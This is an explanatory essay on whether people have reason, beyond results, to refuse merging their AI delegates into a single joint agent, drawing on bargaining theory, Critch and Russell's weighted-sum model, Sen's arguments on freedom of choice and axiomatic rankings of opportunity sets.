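# The value of deciding for oneself as a reason to refuse the merging of AI delegates

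## What would it mean for AI delegates to merge?

An AI delegate is an AI agent that decides and acts for one person, its principal. When the principals of several delegates want different things, the delegates can bargain or commit to an agreement. A more radical proposal, which goes back at least to 2008, is for the delegates to merge. One new agent, the joint agent, would replace them and pursue a single goal that combines the goals of all their principals.

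Discussions of mergers tend to be about whether they are feasible and how much weight each party's goals should get. But even if the joint agent would get everyone the delegates represent results at least as good as before, someone who also cares about deciding for herself might want to refuse. Whether she has a good reason depends on what she would be giving up, which depends on how a merger works.

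### Delegates and their principals

*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that answer to different parties, defines a principal as whoever an agent acts for and is accountable to. A principal can be a company or a team, but the wish to decide for oneself is easiest to study when the principal is one person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability to the agent along with the task.

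A delegate represents one side, even when it has to cooperate with the other. A purchasing agent haggling with a vendor, for example, has to be polite and responsive to the vendor while working for the buyer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this kind of loyalty because most of them picture an agent with only one human in the conversation. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, expects such agents to become people's "faithful representatives", able to negotiate and check agreements cheaply on their behalf.

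### Bargaining, treaties and mergers

Separate delegates that bargain for different people already exist on a small scale. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic gave 69 of its employees a delegate each, built on its Claude models, and let the delegates trade the employees' belongings for a week. The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and none asked its principal for approval before closing a deal. In parallel test runs, Anthropic randomly gave some employees a weaker model. Delegates on the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when they bought, in a market where the median price was $12. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model they had. The experiment is weak evidence about bargaining with high stakes, because the traders were colleagues and the goods were things like snowboards and ping-pong balls.

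Under a treaty the delegates also stay separate, but they or their principals commit in advance to certain conduct. A stylised example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, shows why a treaty is both attractive and fragile. Two parties choose which bargaining agents to deploy. Each party does better with a cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also gains by adding a tool that looks up market prices. They end up with payoffs of (3.90, 3.90), but would have received (3.91, 4.23) if both had paid for stronger models and the second had not added the tool.

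Yet each would be tempted to break a promise to do so. If the second party keeps its word, the first can get 4.84 by switching back to the cheap model. If the first keeps its word, the second can get 5.04 with the cheap model and the tool. So a treaty needs enforcement, and Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediators. A platform might, for instance, forbid the tool or adjust the parties' payments so that cooperating is in their interest. Mediation can still leave a party worse off. In their example, banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party gets 3.85, slightly less than without a mediator.

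In *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) described two AIs that merge by building a third, giving it all their information and assets, and having it maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes its holder prefers. After the merger, there are no longer two parties to hold to a promise. Dai had in mind AIs with their own goals, whereas merged delegates would combine the utility functions of their principals.

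### Why a merger should pay

Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the costs of keeping managers and staff working towards the owners' goals. Dai thought AIs could avoid agency costs too. Each original AI would only have to check once, while they build the merged AI, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Afterwards there would be no rival to fight or partner who might cheat. He concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

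Much depends on that single check, which is easiest to imagine for a program whose goal is written as an explicit function and much harder for a neural network, whose goal nobody has written down. The size of the gain from merging is also uncertain. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets with AI agents, predicts that agents that search and negotiate for people will reduce transaction costs dramatically. This would happen even if the delegates stayed separate. If negotiating adds almost no cost, a merger saves less by eliminating it. A merger would probably still prevent losses from broken promises, since the temptation in Madmon and Tennenholtz's example comes from the payoffs and would exist even without transaction costs.

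### The weighted-sum model

A policy is a complete plan for what an agent will do in every situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one principal more without giving another less. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that such policies achieve. Principals who know which results are available have no reason to accept one off the frontier, because one of them could gain without any other losing.

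This is where the usual model of a joint agent comes from. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that for every Pareto-optimal policy serving two principals there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

w₁ × (principal 1's expected utility) + w₂ × (principal 2's expected utility).

The proof is geometric. Each policy is plotted as a point, with one principal's expected utility on each axis. The set of points is assumed to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays within the set. Then, at any point on the frontier, one can draw a straight line that touches the set there and leaves the rest of the set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights. Critch and Russell ensure convexity by assuming that the agent may choose between two policies by tossing a weighted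 coin at the start, then follow the chosen policy permanently. The expected result of the toss lies on the line between the two policies.

If the principals disagree about facts, the weights may have to change over time. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Given their own beliefs, each expects 27 from a robot that gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, but only 20 from a robot that always cuts the cake in half. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't follow the policy they both prefer. The robot has to give more weight to whoever predicted better, so a merger between people with different beliefs includes a bet on whose predictions will be more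 accurate.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose two principals, Ana and Ben, agree about the facts, so fixed weights are enough. With separate delegates, each gets 4 after losses from bargaining. A joint agent could bring about any of three results, P, Q or R.

| Result | Ana | Ben | Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, 0.7 (Ana) and 0.3 (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate delegates | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
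| P | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

With equal weights, the joint agent chooses Q, and Ana and Ben each gain 2 by merging. With a weight of 0.7 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, it chooses P. P is also on the frontier, but it leaves Ben with 2 instead of the 4 he had before, so he would refuse to merge. The joint agent switches from Q to P when Ana's weight passes 4/7, or about 0.57. If her weight is below 3/7, it chooses R, and Ana would refuse.

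So a merger still requires bargaining, but in one negotiation over the weights, before the joint agent exists. Ana might even hold out for a fair coin toss between P and Q, which is worth 7.5 to her and exactly 4 to Ben. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that parties who find this negotiation too difficult will fall back on separate machines that may compete with each other. He warns that this could mean an arms race between states.

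The example also shows why convexity is needed. Suppose Q gave each party only 5. No other option would be better for both, but no pair of weights would make the joint agent choose Q, because at any weights either P or R scores at least 5.5. If coin tosses are allowed, an even toss between P and R gives each party 5.5 on average, so Q is no longer on the frontier.

Equal weights are also less fair than they sound. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but if we double Ben's numbers, equal weights select R, with a sum of 20 against 18 for Q (before halving). The weights are meaningless until Ana and Ben agree on a scale, so a dispute about the scale is in effect a dispute about the weights.

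### How much of this exists

Single agents that serve several people already exist in a limited form. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model such an agent as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. They tested 26 language models, mostly with simulated users, on handling conflicting instructions, guarding confidential data and scheduling meetings. The best scheduler, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when the users' requests agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation.

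These scores are decent, but the task is some way short of a merger. Yang and colleagues set the weights and rules themselves, so the tests measure whether a model obeys a stated ranking of people, not whether it can combine what they want. The users shared one assistant and had no delegates of their own to give up. A full merger, in which working delegates hand everything to a successor they have verified, is still a theoretical proposal.

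### What a principal gives up

Before a merger, Ana may hold several rights over her delegate that she no longer holds over the joint agent:

- sole authority to instruct it, where the joint agent answers to a goal that she shares with Ben;
- a veto over what it does in her name;
- the power to replace it with another delegate;
- the power to leave, taking her assets with her.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about people who let an AI operate their online accounts, includes much of this in its definition of delegating. The user must be able to withdraw the agent's authority, and the agent represents her without taking her place. If she can't revoke the arrangement, it starts to look like a transfer of the account. Dai's merger looks very much like a transfer because it involves handing over all assets.

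A better design would not obviously avoid these losses. *MPAC* notes that when agents with different principals disagree, nobody has the authority to decide. A merger removes that deadlock, and with it Ana's ability to hold out. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* adds that an AI that its human can shut down or alter could seemingly not merge with one that lacks this feature or has it in a different form. Ben, for example, accepted Q on the understanding that the joint agent would keep pursuing the agreed goal, and he has little reason to accept it if Ana can rewrite that goal next week.

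Ana may hold these rights, but keeping the delegates separate doesn't guarantee them. In Project Deal, each employee had their own delegate but no veto during the trading.

### The question

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. Ben's veto has instrumental value because it protects him against weights that would produce P, and against a joint agent that has misunderstood what he wants. In practice, these may be his best reasons to refuse a merger, but someone who cared only about results could accept both.

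To find out whether there is any other kind of reason, we have to set aside the worry about results. Suppose Ana and Ben know for certain that the joint agent will bring them (4, 4), exactly what their separate delegates would have got. The numbers measure how things turn out for them, excluding any value they place on deciding. If something of value is still lost, then deciding has intrinsic value, at least for them. Now suppose the joint agent will bring them (6, 6), and ask whether the loss is still there and whether a gain of 2 makes up for it. A sceptic will reply that Ana stopped deciding on the day she appointed a delegate and so has little left to lose, but that day she could still have dismissed it.

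## Why might choosing have value beyond what is chosen?

Suppose the joint agent gives Ana exactly what she would have picked herself. Most economic theory implies that she has lost nothing, but the economist Amartya Sen doubted this. His examples involve shoppers, people who fast and guests at a party rather than AI delegates, but in each, as in Ana's case, a person ends up with the same thing whether or not she chose it.

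### A consumer with one option left

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, illustrates the usual view with the budget set, which contains every combination of goods that a consumer can afford at current prices. Say Ana can afford five dishes for lunch and likes the soup best. Standard theory gives a set of options S the value of its best member:

V(S) = the highest u(x) among all x in S,

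where u(x) is how much she values option x. If the other four dishes sell out, the highest value is still that of the soup, so on this theory Ana is exactly as well off as before.

Sen agrees that this follows if opportunities matter only for what people get out of them. But he argues that economists have not always thought so, and that the disagreement does not divide left from right. Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly because freedom is productive, while James Buchanan, whose politics were similar, valued democratic rights apart from their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by the income they generate, while Marx valued them for their own sake. Sen also cites the economist John Hicks, who thought that Adam Smith and his followers treated efficiency as only a secondary argument for economic freedom.

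The lunch example doesn't refute the standard view, since someone who holds it can agree that Ana has lost nothing. If that answer makes us uneasy, we may be worrying that whoever removed the other dishes was only guessing that she likes soup, or that she will want a salad tomorrow. These are worries about results, and they would disappear if the guess were certain to be right every day.

### Freedom, well-being and social judgement

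Sen warns against confusing how much freedom a person has with what it adds to her well-being, or with how much it should count when we judge a society or an action. Ana could have had five dishes and now she can have one, so she has less freedom of choice, whatever we think of its value. (How much less is a harder question, with its own formal literature.) Some economists argue that her freedom hasn't changed unless her choice changes, but Sen calls this a non sequitur. Her loss of freedom doesn't imply that her life is worse, or that the canteen has wronged her.

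Whether Ana is worse off and whether the merger is justified can also be separate questions. If the joint agent gets her the same 4 as before, she might accept that she is no worse off but still object that Ben merged their delegates without asking her. Or she might feel worse off for having less say, yet think the merger justified because it raises both their results from 4 to 6.

Most of the evidence in Sen's lecture is about how public policy, such as the distribution of food and health care, can give people more freedom to live long lives. He also argues that political freedom is a means to this end. India had had no famine since independence in 1947, and Sen gives part of the credit to newspapers and opposition parties, which forced governments to act early. In China, where the state controlled the press, the famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people, depending on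 the estimate. He doesn't claim that a free press is enough. India's higher ordinary death rate was causing about 3.3 million more deaths a year than China's rate would have.

These figures strongly support political freedom, but they don't show whether it would still matter under a government that reliably fed everyone without it. Sen's evidence on that point is much weaker. He mentions the election in which Indians voted out Indira Gandhi's government after its emergency rule, and infers that even the poorest care about political freedom. They may well care about it, but they also had reason to fear what an unchecked government would do to them next.

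### Fasting and starving

Sen's argument that choosing has intrinsic value rests mainly on examples, and the best is fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Sen thinks an account of how their lives are going has to include this difference.

Sen suggests two ways of taking the value of choosing into account. One is to treat choosing as something people value in itself, like moving about freely or being well nourished. The other is to describe each option together with its alternatives, writing x/S for choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, and the person picks x again, she now has x/T instead of x/S. Sen regards the difference between the two methods as mostly a matter of form.

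Either method causes trouble for a common test of rationality, which Sen calls Property α. Someone who chooses x from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. A man who is fasting might choose to eat nothing when he could have a full meal or a piece of bread. If the full meal is no longer available, eating nothing is much less of a sacrifice, and he may eat the bread. Sen's own example is a reader who prefers *The Times* to other newspapers and to reading no newspaper. If the government banned all the others, he might give up newspapers. Both men fail the test, though neither seems irrational.

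If we write the alternatives into every option, nobody can violate Property α, because x/S and x/T are now different options and a choice from one set can never conflict with a choice from the other. Sen accepts that Property α then demands nothing. The notation lets us record the value of choosing, but it can't show that choosing has any, since we could just as well include the colour of the waiter's tie in the description of each dish. Gustafsson (2019) points out in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that what the two hungry people could have chosen still explains the difference between them, however we describe their options.

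We need a reason to think that the alternatives matter and the tie doesn't. There is a good one for fasting, because the point of a fast is to give something up, and nobody can give up what he couldn't have had. Presents and apologies are similar. An apology that someone else makes for you without your knowledge is hardly an apology from you. Such a reason is much harder to find for lunch. Soup that Ana picked from five dishes is the same to her as soup she was given without a choice, unless she cares about picking it. The fasting example therefore supports a narrower claim than Sen's suggestion that choosing may itself be an important part of a person's life.

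Sen's comparison of fasting with starving also has a confounder, because people who starve are usually poor and frightened and don't know when they will eat again. That accounts for most of the difference between their lives and those of people who fast. A case with two monks isolates the choice. Each goes without food for two days, knowing that he will eat on the third. Both believe there is food in their larders, but one larder is empty. Their two days feel exactly alike. By Sen's definition, only the monk with the full larder has fasted, because only he could have eaten. If the other monk has missed something, then being able to choose has a value that the feeling of choosing doesn't capture. That seems plausible, but the loss is tiny compared with the difference between fasting and starving.

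### When it matters who chose

The hungry men's choices change with the options open to them. Sen argued ten years later, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), that preferences can also be chooser-dependent, meaning that they change with who makes the choice. He distinguished the culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, from the comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led to it.

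A guest arrives at a garden party and sees one chair that is clearly the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host told him to sit there. Left to himself, he takes a plainer one. If we look only at where he sits, he seems to contradict himself. But he can have a perfectly consistent ranking of comprehensive outcomes, from best to worst:

1. the host gives him the comfortable chair;
2. he takes a plain chair himself;
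3. he takes the comfortable chair himself.

He might be protecting his reputation, think it wrong to grab the best seat, dislike the looks he would get, or just be following the usual manners.

This example counts against refusing a merger, because the guest does better when someone else decides. Similarly, Ana might be too embarrassed to press Ben for a larger share of a bargain, but happy if a joint agent arrived at one that he had agreed to accept. Losing the choice would then be one reason for her to merge.

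Voting, by contrast, may show that people value taking part in a choice as well as its result. A voter in a national election knows that her ballot will almost certainly not decide who wins. If she cared only about the result, she would have little reason to vote. One explanation of why she votes is that she wants to have taken part, so she ranks "my candidate won and I voted" above "my candidate won and I stayed at home". If a clerk who knew her views filled in her ballot correctly, the count would be the same as if she had done it herself, but she wouldn't have voted. High turnout doesn't prove that people think like this, since some vote out of habit or because their neighbours would notice if they didn't.

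Preferences can therefore depend on who does the choosing, and this chooser dependence can favour either making a choice, as in voting, or being spared one, as in taking a chair. So Ana is not irrational merely because she turns down a merger with an identical culmination outcome. But she has to say which of her decisions are of each kind.

### Keeping options open

A simpler explanation of why people like to have options is that they don't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. He assumed that she considers a menu at least as good as any part of it. She may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either menu alone. The standard theory rules that out, because the best item on the combined menu is already on one of the two. Kreps showed that, given one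 further condition, she behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

Suppose Ana has to book a restaurant today for Friday. She is equally likely to want fish or meat by then. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, and so is one that serves only meat. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because on Friday she will know what she wants. Having the choice is worth 3. In general, the value of a menu A is

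V(A) = the sum, over all possible tastes s, of p(s) × the highest u(x, s) among all x in A,

where p(s) is the probability that she will have taste s.

If the joint agent orders for her and guesses her taste correctly with probability q, she can expect 10q + 4(1 − q). This is 7 if it tosses a coin, 9.4 if it is right nine times out of ten, and 10 if it is always right. She would gain 6(1 − q) by ordering for herself, and this gain falls to zero when the agent knows her future tastes. So if choosing has value only because her future tastes are uncertain, she loses nothing by letting a perfect joint agent order for her.

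But is it the whole explanation? Kreps proved only that she behaves *as if* she were uncertain. Suppose Ana already knows that she will want fish. Fish is worth 10 to her, meat 4, and having a choice is worth an extra 1 for its own sake. She then values the fish menu at 10, the meat menu at 4 and the full menu at 11. Someone who sees only these valuations could explain them without assuming that she cares about choosing at all:

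| Possible future taste | Fish only | Meat only | Both, choosing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers fish (probability ½) | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Prefers meat (probability ½) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 10 | 4 | 11 |

The averages match, so we can't tell from her valuations of menus whether she is uncertain or likes to choose. The problem extends beyond these particular numbers. Kreps's further condition is that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a larger menu makes no difference either. Someone who strictly prefers every larger menu satisfies this condition automatically, because new items always make a difference to her. His theorem is compatible with intrinsic value, but it shows that we can describe the same behaviour without it. To separate the two explanations, we have to remove the uncertainty and see whether she still wants to choose.

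The numbers in the table are only one of many sets that would fit. In later work, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) obtained a unique result by letting the person choose among a richer collection of menus. They also allowed her to prefer commitment in some contingencies, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, modelled people who expect that something they can't foresee will change what they want. To be certain of Ana's future tastes, a joint agent would have to know what she will want in situations nobody has yet thought of. Until it can, keeping some choices open is a sensible precaution, even for a person who cares only about results.

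### Freedom as a kind of money

The political philosopher Ian Carter compares freedom with money. Schmidt (2025) explains the comparison in *Do we have too much choice?*. We want money not just for a particular bar of chocolate or recording of Mozart, but for whatever we may turn out to desire. Carter calls this non-specific instrumental value, meaning that money is a means to valuable things in general, whichever they are. Freedom can have the same kind of value.

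This differs slightly from Kreps's explanation, because Ana doesn't need to assign probabilities to a list of possible tastes. It is enough that she can't say what her freedom will be good for. Carter doesn't think this fully explains the value of freedom. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he describes freedom as valuable "as such", and also for the things it brings about or is part of.

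If we take the comparison with money literally, people would again lose little by letting a perfect joint agent choose for them. Someone whose benefactor reliably gave her whatever she came to want would have no use for a bank account. But Schmidt's reasons for valuing choice show that a benefactor can't supply everything people get from choosing. One reason is that people's preferences change more than they tend to expect. Another is that people need to look at several houses or jobs before they settle on one. Neither reason would matter if the agent knew Ana's future tastes and everything on the market.

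Schmidt also argues that people develop their tastes, values and capacity to act by trying things out. It is then unclear which tastes the joint agent is supposed to know, because a person's future tastes may depend on who decides. Suppose Ana would grow fond of sailing if she spent a few years choosing her own hobbies, badly at first, but of gardening if the agent chose them for her. The agent could satisfy either set of tastes perfectly, so knowing what they would be doesn't settle which it should bring about.

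Choosing has instrumental value when Ana learns from it, and the agent can't provide that benefit by choosing for her, just as nobody can get fit by sending someone else to the gym. So she can have reason to keep a decision even if deciding has no intrinsic value. This reason is limited, because she could presumably learn from a fairly small number of decisions and leave the rest to the agent. It also disappears if we count her development among the results and stipulate that the agent makes up for any loss.

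Schmidt's other reasons are closer to Sen's. One is that people express themselves through their choices, and clothes that an AI agent picks can suit Ana perfectly without expressing anything she decided. Schmidt also cites the philosopher Tom Hurka, who thinks agency requires being able to reject options. On that view, having some choice is part of agency, so anyone who values agency intrinsically must also value some choice intrinsically. A critic can deny that agency has intrinsic value, but the AI agent's excellent results don't disprove it.

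### The costs of having to choose

A perfect joint agent may even be better than choosing, if choosing is itself a burden. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that it can be in his essay *Is more choice better than less?* (1982). He rejected a simple argument for more choice, summarised in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*: an extra option benefits those who want it and can't harm those who don't, because nobody has to take it.

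One problem with this argument is that decisions take time and effort, even when people end up with what they would have had anyway. Another is that having a choice can make people responsible for the outcome. A class at Pomona College discussed Dworkin's example of prenatal tests. Where parents can test for Down's syndrome and legally end a pregnancy, having a child with the condition is more a matter of choice than it used to be. Parents who would have had the child in any case may now have to answer for it. Refusing the test is also a choice, so they can't avoid having to decide.

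The effort of choosing is an instrumental burden, and the joint agent would save Ana all of it. She would also no longer be responsible for each decision, although she would still be responsible for having agreed to the merger. On balance, the burdens Dworkin identifies favour merging.

His example also gives Sen some unexpected support. The parents have the same child and may lead the same life as they would have without the test. Only the comprehensive outcome differs, because they now count as having chosen it. If that can make their situation worse, it is hard to see why having chosen something could never make a situation better. We take pride in some decisions for much the same reason that we dread others. Someone who accepts that responsibility is a real burden, apart from the results, can't dismiss the value of choosing merely because the results are the same.

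Schmidt notes that Dworkin set out only to find cases in which more choice isn't desirable. Psychologists have since tested whether more choice is harmful in general. Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of "choice overload" in 2010 and found an average effect of practically zero, though more options helped in some studies and hurt in others. In 2015, Chernev and colleagues linked the harmful cases to difficult tasks, complicated sets of options, unclear preferences and the chooser's goals. Most of this research is about shopping and measures how people feel shortly afterwards. It gives Ana no general reason to stop choosing, and it provides very little evidence about large decisions such as a career.

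### Can choice have intrinsic value at all?

Gustafsson offers a more ambitious objection. He argues that freedom of choice can't have intrinsic value, because if it did, five plausible conditions would have to hold, and they contradict each other:

- If a rational person could prefer either of two options, being able to choose between them gives her better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
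- Adding options makes her freedom of choice no better if she already has an option that every rational person would prefer to all the new ones.
- Adding options never makes it worse.
- A single option offers no freedom of choice, so no situation with one option is better in this respect than another.
- If one situation is at least as good in this respect as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

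His insurance example is enough to produce the contradiction. Ana can get insurance for free, buy it or go without. Every rational person would prefer free insurance to the other two options, so if free insurance is all she can have, adding the other two makes her freedom of choice neither better nor worse. Having all three options is at least as good as having only the choice between buying and going without. That choice is better than being forced to buy, since rational people can disagree about whether insurance is worth its price. So being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it, even though neither situation offers any choice.

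The condition about inferior options is the easiest to doubt, though Sen seems to accept something like it. In a passage that Gustafsson quotes, he remarks that someone's opportunities needn't improve if she can also have a second car just like the first but with a defective gearbox. But while Ana would be foolish to refuse free insurance, she may reasonably want to be offered it rather than have it imposed on her. If being able to refuse is worth something even when no sensible person would refuse, the condition is false and the contradiction disappears. Gustafsson could reply that Ana minds being pushed around, which is a complaint about how others treat her and not about the options she lacks. In that case, the proof shows less than it seems to, because Ana could have the same complaint about a merger.

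Even if the condition is true, it doesn't show that a perfect joint agent takes away only worthless options. It applies when the agent books Ana the same seat on the same flight for less money, since no rational person would prefer to pay more. But suppose she could take a safe job or a better-paid one, and the agent knows for certain that she would take the safe one. The safe job is then best for her, but other rational people would still choose the better-paid one. By Gustafsson's first condition, if freedom of choice has intrinsic value, she loses some of that value when the agent decides.

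### What a perfect joint agent can't deliver

We have been assuming that the joint agent always delivers the best option, but that can't be true in some of Sen's examples. If the agent knows that Ana would choose to fast and keeps food away from her, she goes without food, but she doesn't fast. In Sen's notation, she wants x/S, but the agent has given her x from a set with nothing else in it. She can fast only if the agent leaves food within reach and lets her decide. The same goes for a vote she wants to cast herself.

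These arguments fully pass the test, but only for acts that would be something else if another person decided on them. They may not show that choosing has intrinsic value, since one could say that the fast is what has value and choice is only a necessary part of it. For Ana this makes little practical difference, because she can't keep the fast and give up the choice. More importantly, AI delegates do few things of this kind. Anthropic's employees let their delegates trade snowboards and ping-pong balls, and it is hard to see why a second-hand snowboard should be worth less to someone because her delegate picked it.

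The budget set example gives weaker support for the value of choosing. Much of the discomfort with leaving a consumer only her favourite dish comes from the thought that she might change her mind, or that somebody might have misjudged her. These concerns are instrumental, and a joint agent that knew her future tastes would remove them. The remaining claim is that she is worse off simply because she didn't choose, which is true if she cares about choosing her lunch but has little support if she doesn't.

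The newspaper example applies only to some mergers. The reader gives up *The Times* because the government has banned the alternatives, and he would do so even if it had correctly identified his favourite paper. Schmidt makes the related point that people normally have to leave each other some choices if they are to respect each other as free and equal. Both are reasons for Ana to object if Ben or a platform merges her delegate without her consent, however good the results. They are much weaker if she agreed to the merger, understood what she was giving up and could have said no.

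## How can the freedom in a set of options be ranked?

When four of the five dishes on the lunch menu sold out, Ana had less freedom of choice, because everything on the new menu had also been on the old one. It is harder to say whether she has more freedom with soup and salad than with fish, pasta and bread. To measure how much freedom she loses in a merger, we need a way to compare sets of options that overlap only partly or not at all.

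Economists usually start with conditions, called axioms, that any sensible ranking should satisfy, then work out which rankings satisfy them all.

### Three axioms

The best-known attempt comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same. A ∪ {x} is the set we get by adding option x to A. The axioms, with short names for convenience, are:

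- No choice: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice. In symbols, {x} ~ {y}.
- Some choice: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. In symbols, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their ranking. In symbols, if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Pattanaik and Xu also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They prove that for finite sets only one ranking satisfies all this:

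A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A. In other words, we can only count. They didn't mean this as a recommendation, and their own summary calls counting a "naive principle". The theorem is interesting because the axioms look so harmless.

### Why only counting satisfies them

Ranking sets by their number of options satisfies the axioms, because all sets with one option tie, a set of two ranks above a set of one, and adding a new option to each of two sets doesn't change which is larger. The harder part is proving that no other ranking satisfies them.

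A small case contains the main idea. Compare {soup, salad} with {fish, pasta}:

1. By No choice, {salad} ~ {pasta}. Add soup to both, and by Independence {soup, salad} ~ {soup, pasta}.
2. By No choice, {soup} ~ {fish}. Add pasta to both, and by Independence {soup, pasta} ~ {fish, pasta}.
3. By transitivity, {soup, salad} ~ {fish, pasta}.

We have turned one menu into the other by swapping one dish at a time, without any change in freedom. The same method works for sets of any size. Suppose all sets with n options tie, and let A and B be two sets with n + 1 options each. If A and B share an option, we can remove it from both. The remaining sets have n options each, so they tie, and by Independence they still tie when we put the shared option back.

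If A and B have no options in common, let C be the set B with one option b replaced by an option a from A. C shares a with A, and shares all but one of its options with B. So A ~ C and C ~ B, and by transitivity A ~ B. Since sets with one option tie, so do sets with two, then sets with three, and so on.

It remains to show that a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one. Let A have more options than B, and let F be a part of A with exactly as many options as B, so that F ~ B. Take an option f from F and an option g that is in A but not in F. By Some choice, {f, g} ≻ {f}. Now add the rest of F to both sides, one option at a time. Independence works in both directions, so a strict ranking can't become a tie, and we get F ∪ {g} ≻ F. Repeating this for each remaining option in A gives A ≻ F. Since F ~ B, A ≻ B.

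### The train and the two cars

Pattanaik and Xu themselves gave a counterexample, which van Hees (2004) retells in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. The No choice axiom implies that someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If each is also given the option of a red car, the Independence axiom implies that they still have equal freedom, {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}, even though the first person can now choose how to travel and the second can choose only the colour of the car.

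The No choice principle seems reasonable here, because each traveller starts with only one option. The odd verdict comes from Independence, which wrongly implies that adding the red car gives as much extra freedom to the traveller with the blue car as to the one with the train. Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping Independence for this reason.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, concludes instead that No choice is the axiom really responsible for counting. He splits Independence into one half about adding the same option to two sets and another about removing it. He rejects the second half, because two menus might tie only because both include an excellent dish. He also weakens Some choice, so that a second option need not add freedom but can't reduce it. The rankings that remain all count options up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of three, for example, a third option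 adds freedom but a fourth adds none, and with a ceiling of one, all sets tie.

He is right that weakening the other axioms in this way leaves us close to counting options. But all his rankings still treat the train and the red car as equal to the two cars, because each set has two options. Foster considers the half about adding options fundamental to the notion of freedom. If we accept No choice and think that similarity matters, we have to give up that half too.

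### Three dreadful options

Sen objected to No choice. Suppose he wants to go home from the office on foot, and he may either only hop on one leg or only walk normally. He thought it absurd to say that he has exactly as much effective freedom in both cases. Similarly, a choice between three dreadful options should not rank equal to a choice between three excellent ones, though counting gives each a score of three. Sen also had doubts about Some choice, since being allowed to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

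One possible reply uses van Hees's distinction between how much freedom people have and how valuable it is. Someone with three dreadful job offers has as many jobs to choose from as someone with three excellent ones, but she lacks a good job. This reply suits Ana's problem, because we want to know what she loses apart from results. If our measure of freedom goes up whenever her options get better, we will count the good results of a merger twice, once as results and once as freedom, and may overlook a loss of choice.

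But if we only count options, a company could offer Ana fifty useless settings and claim to have made her much freer. We may want a measure of freedom to exclude options that nobody could have a reason to choose, even if we don't want good results to raise the score.

### Counting different kinds of option

Pattanaik and Xu address the case of the two cars in a later paper (2000). They take as given which pairs of options are similar, then sort the options in a set into as few groups as they can, with all the options in a group similar to each other. The number of groups measures how much freedom the set offers. The two cars form one group, so they offer no more freedom than one car, while the train and the red car form two.

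The drawback is that this method treats any two options as either similar or not, without degrees of similarity. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus then offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine. The method also doesn't answer Sen's objection, since three dreadful options can be very different.

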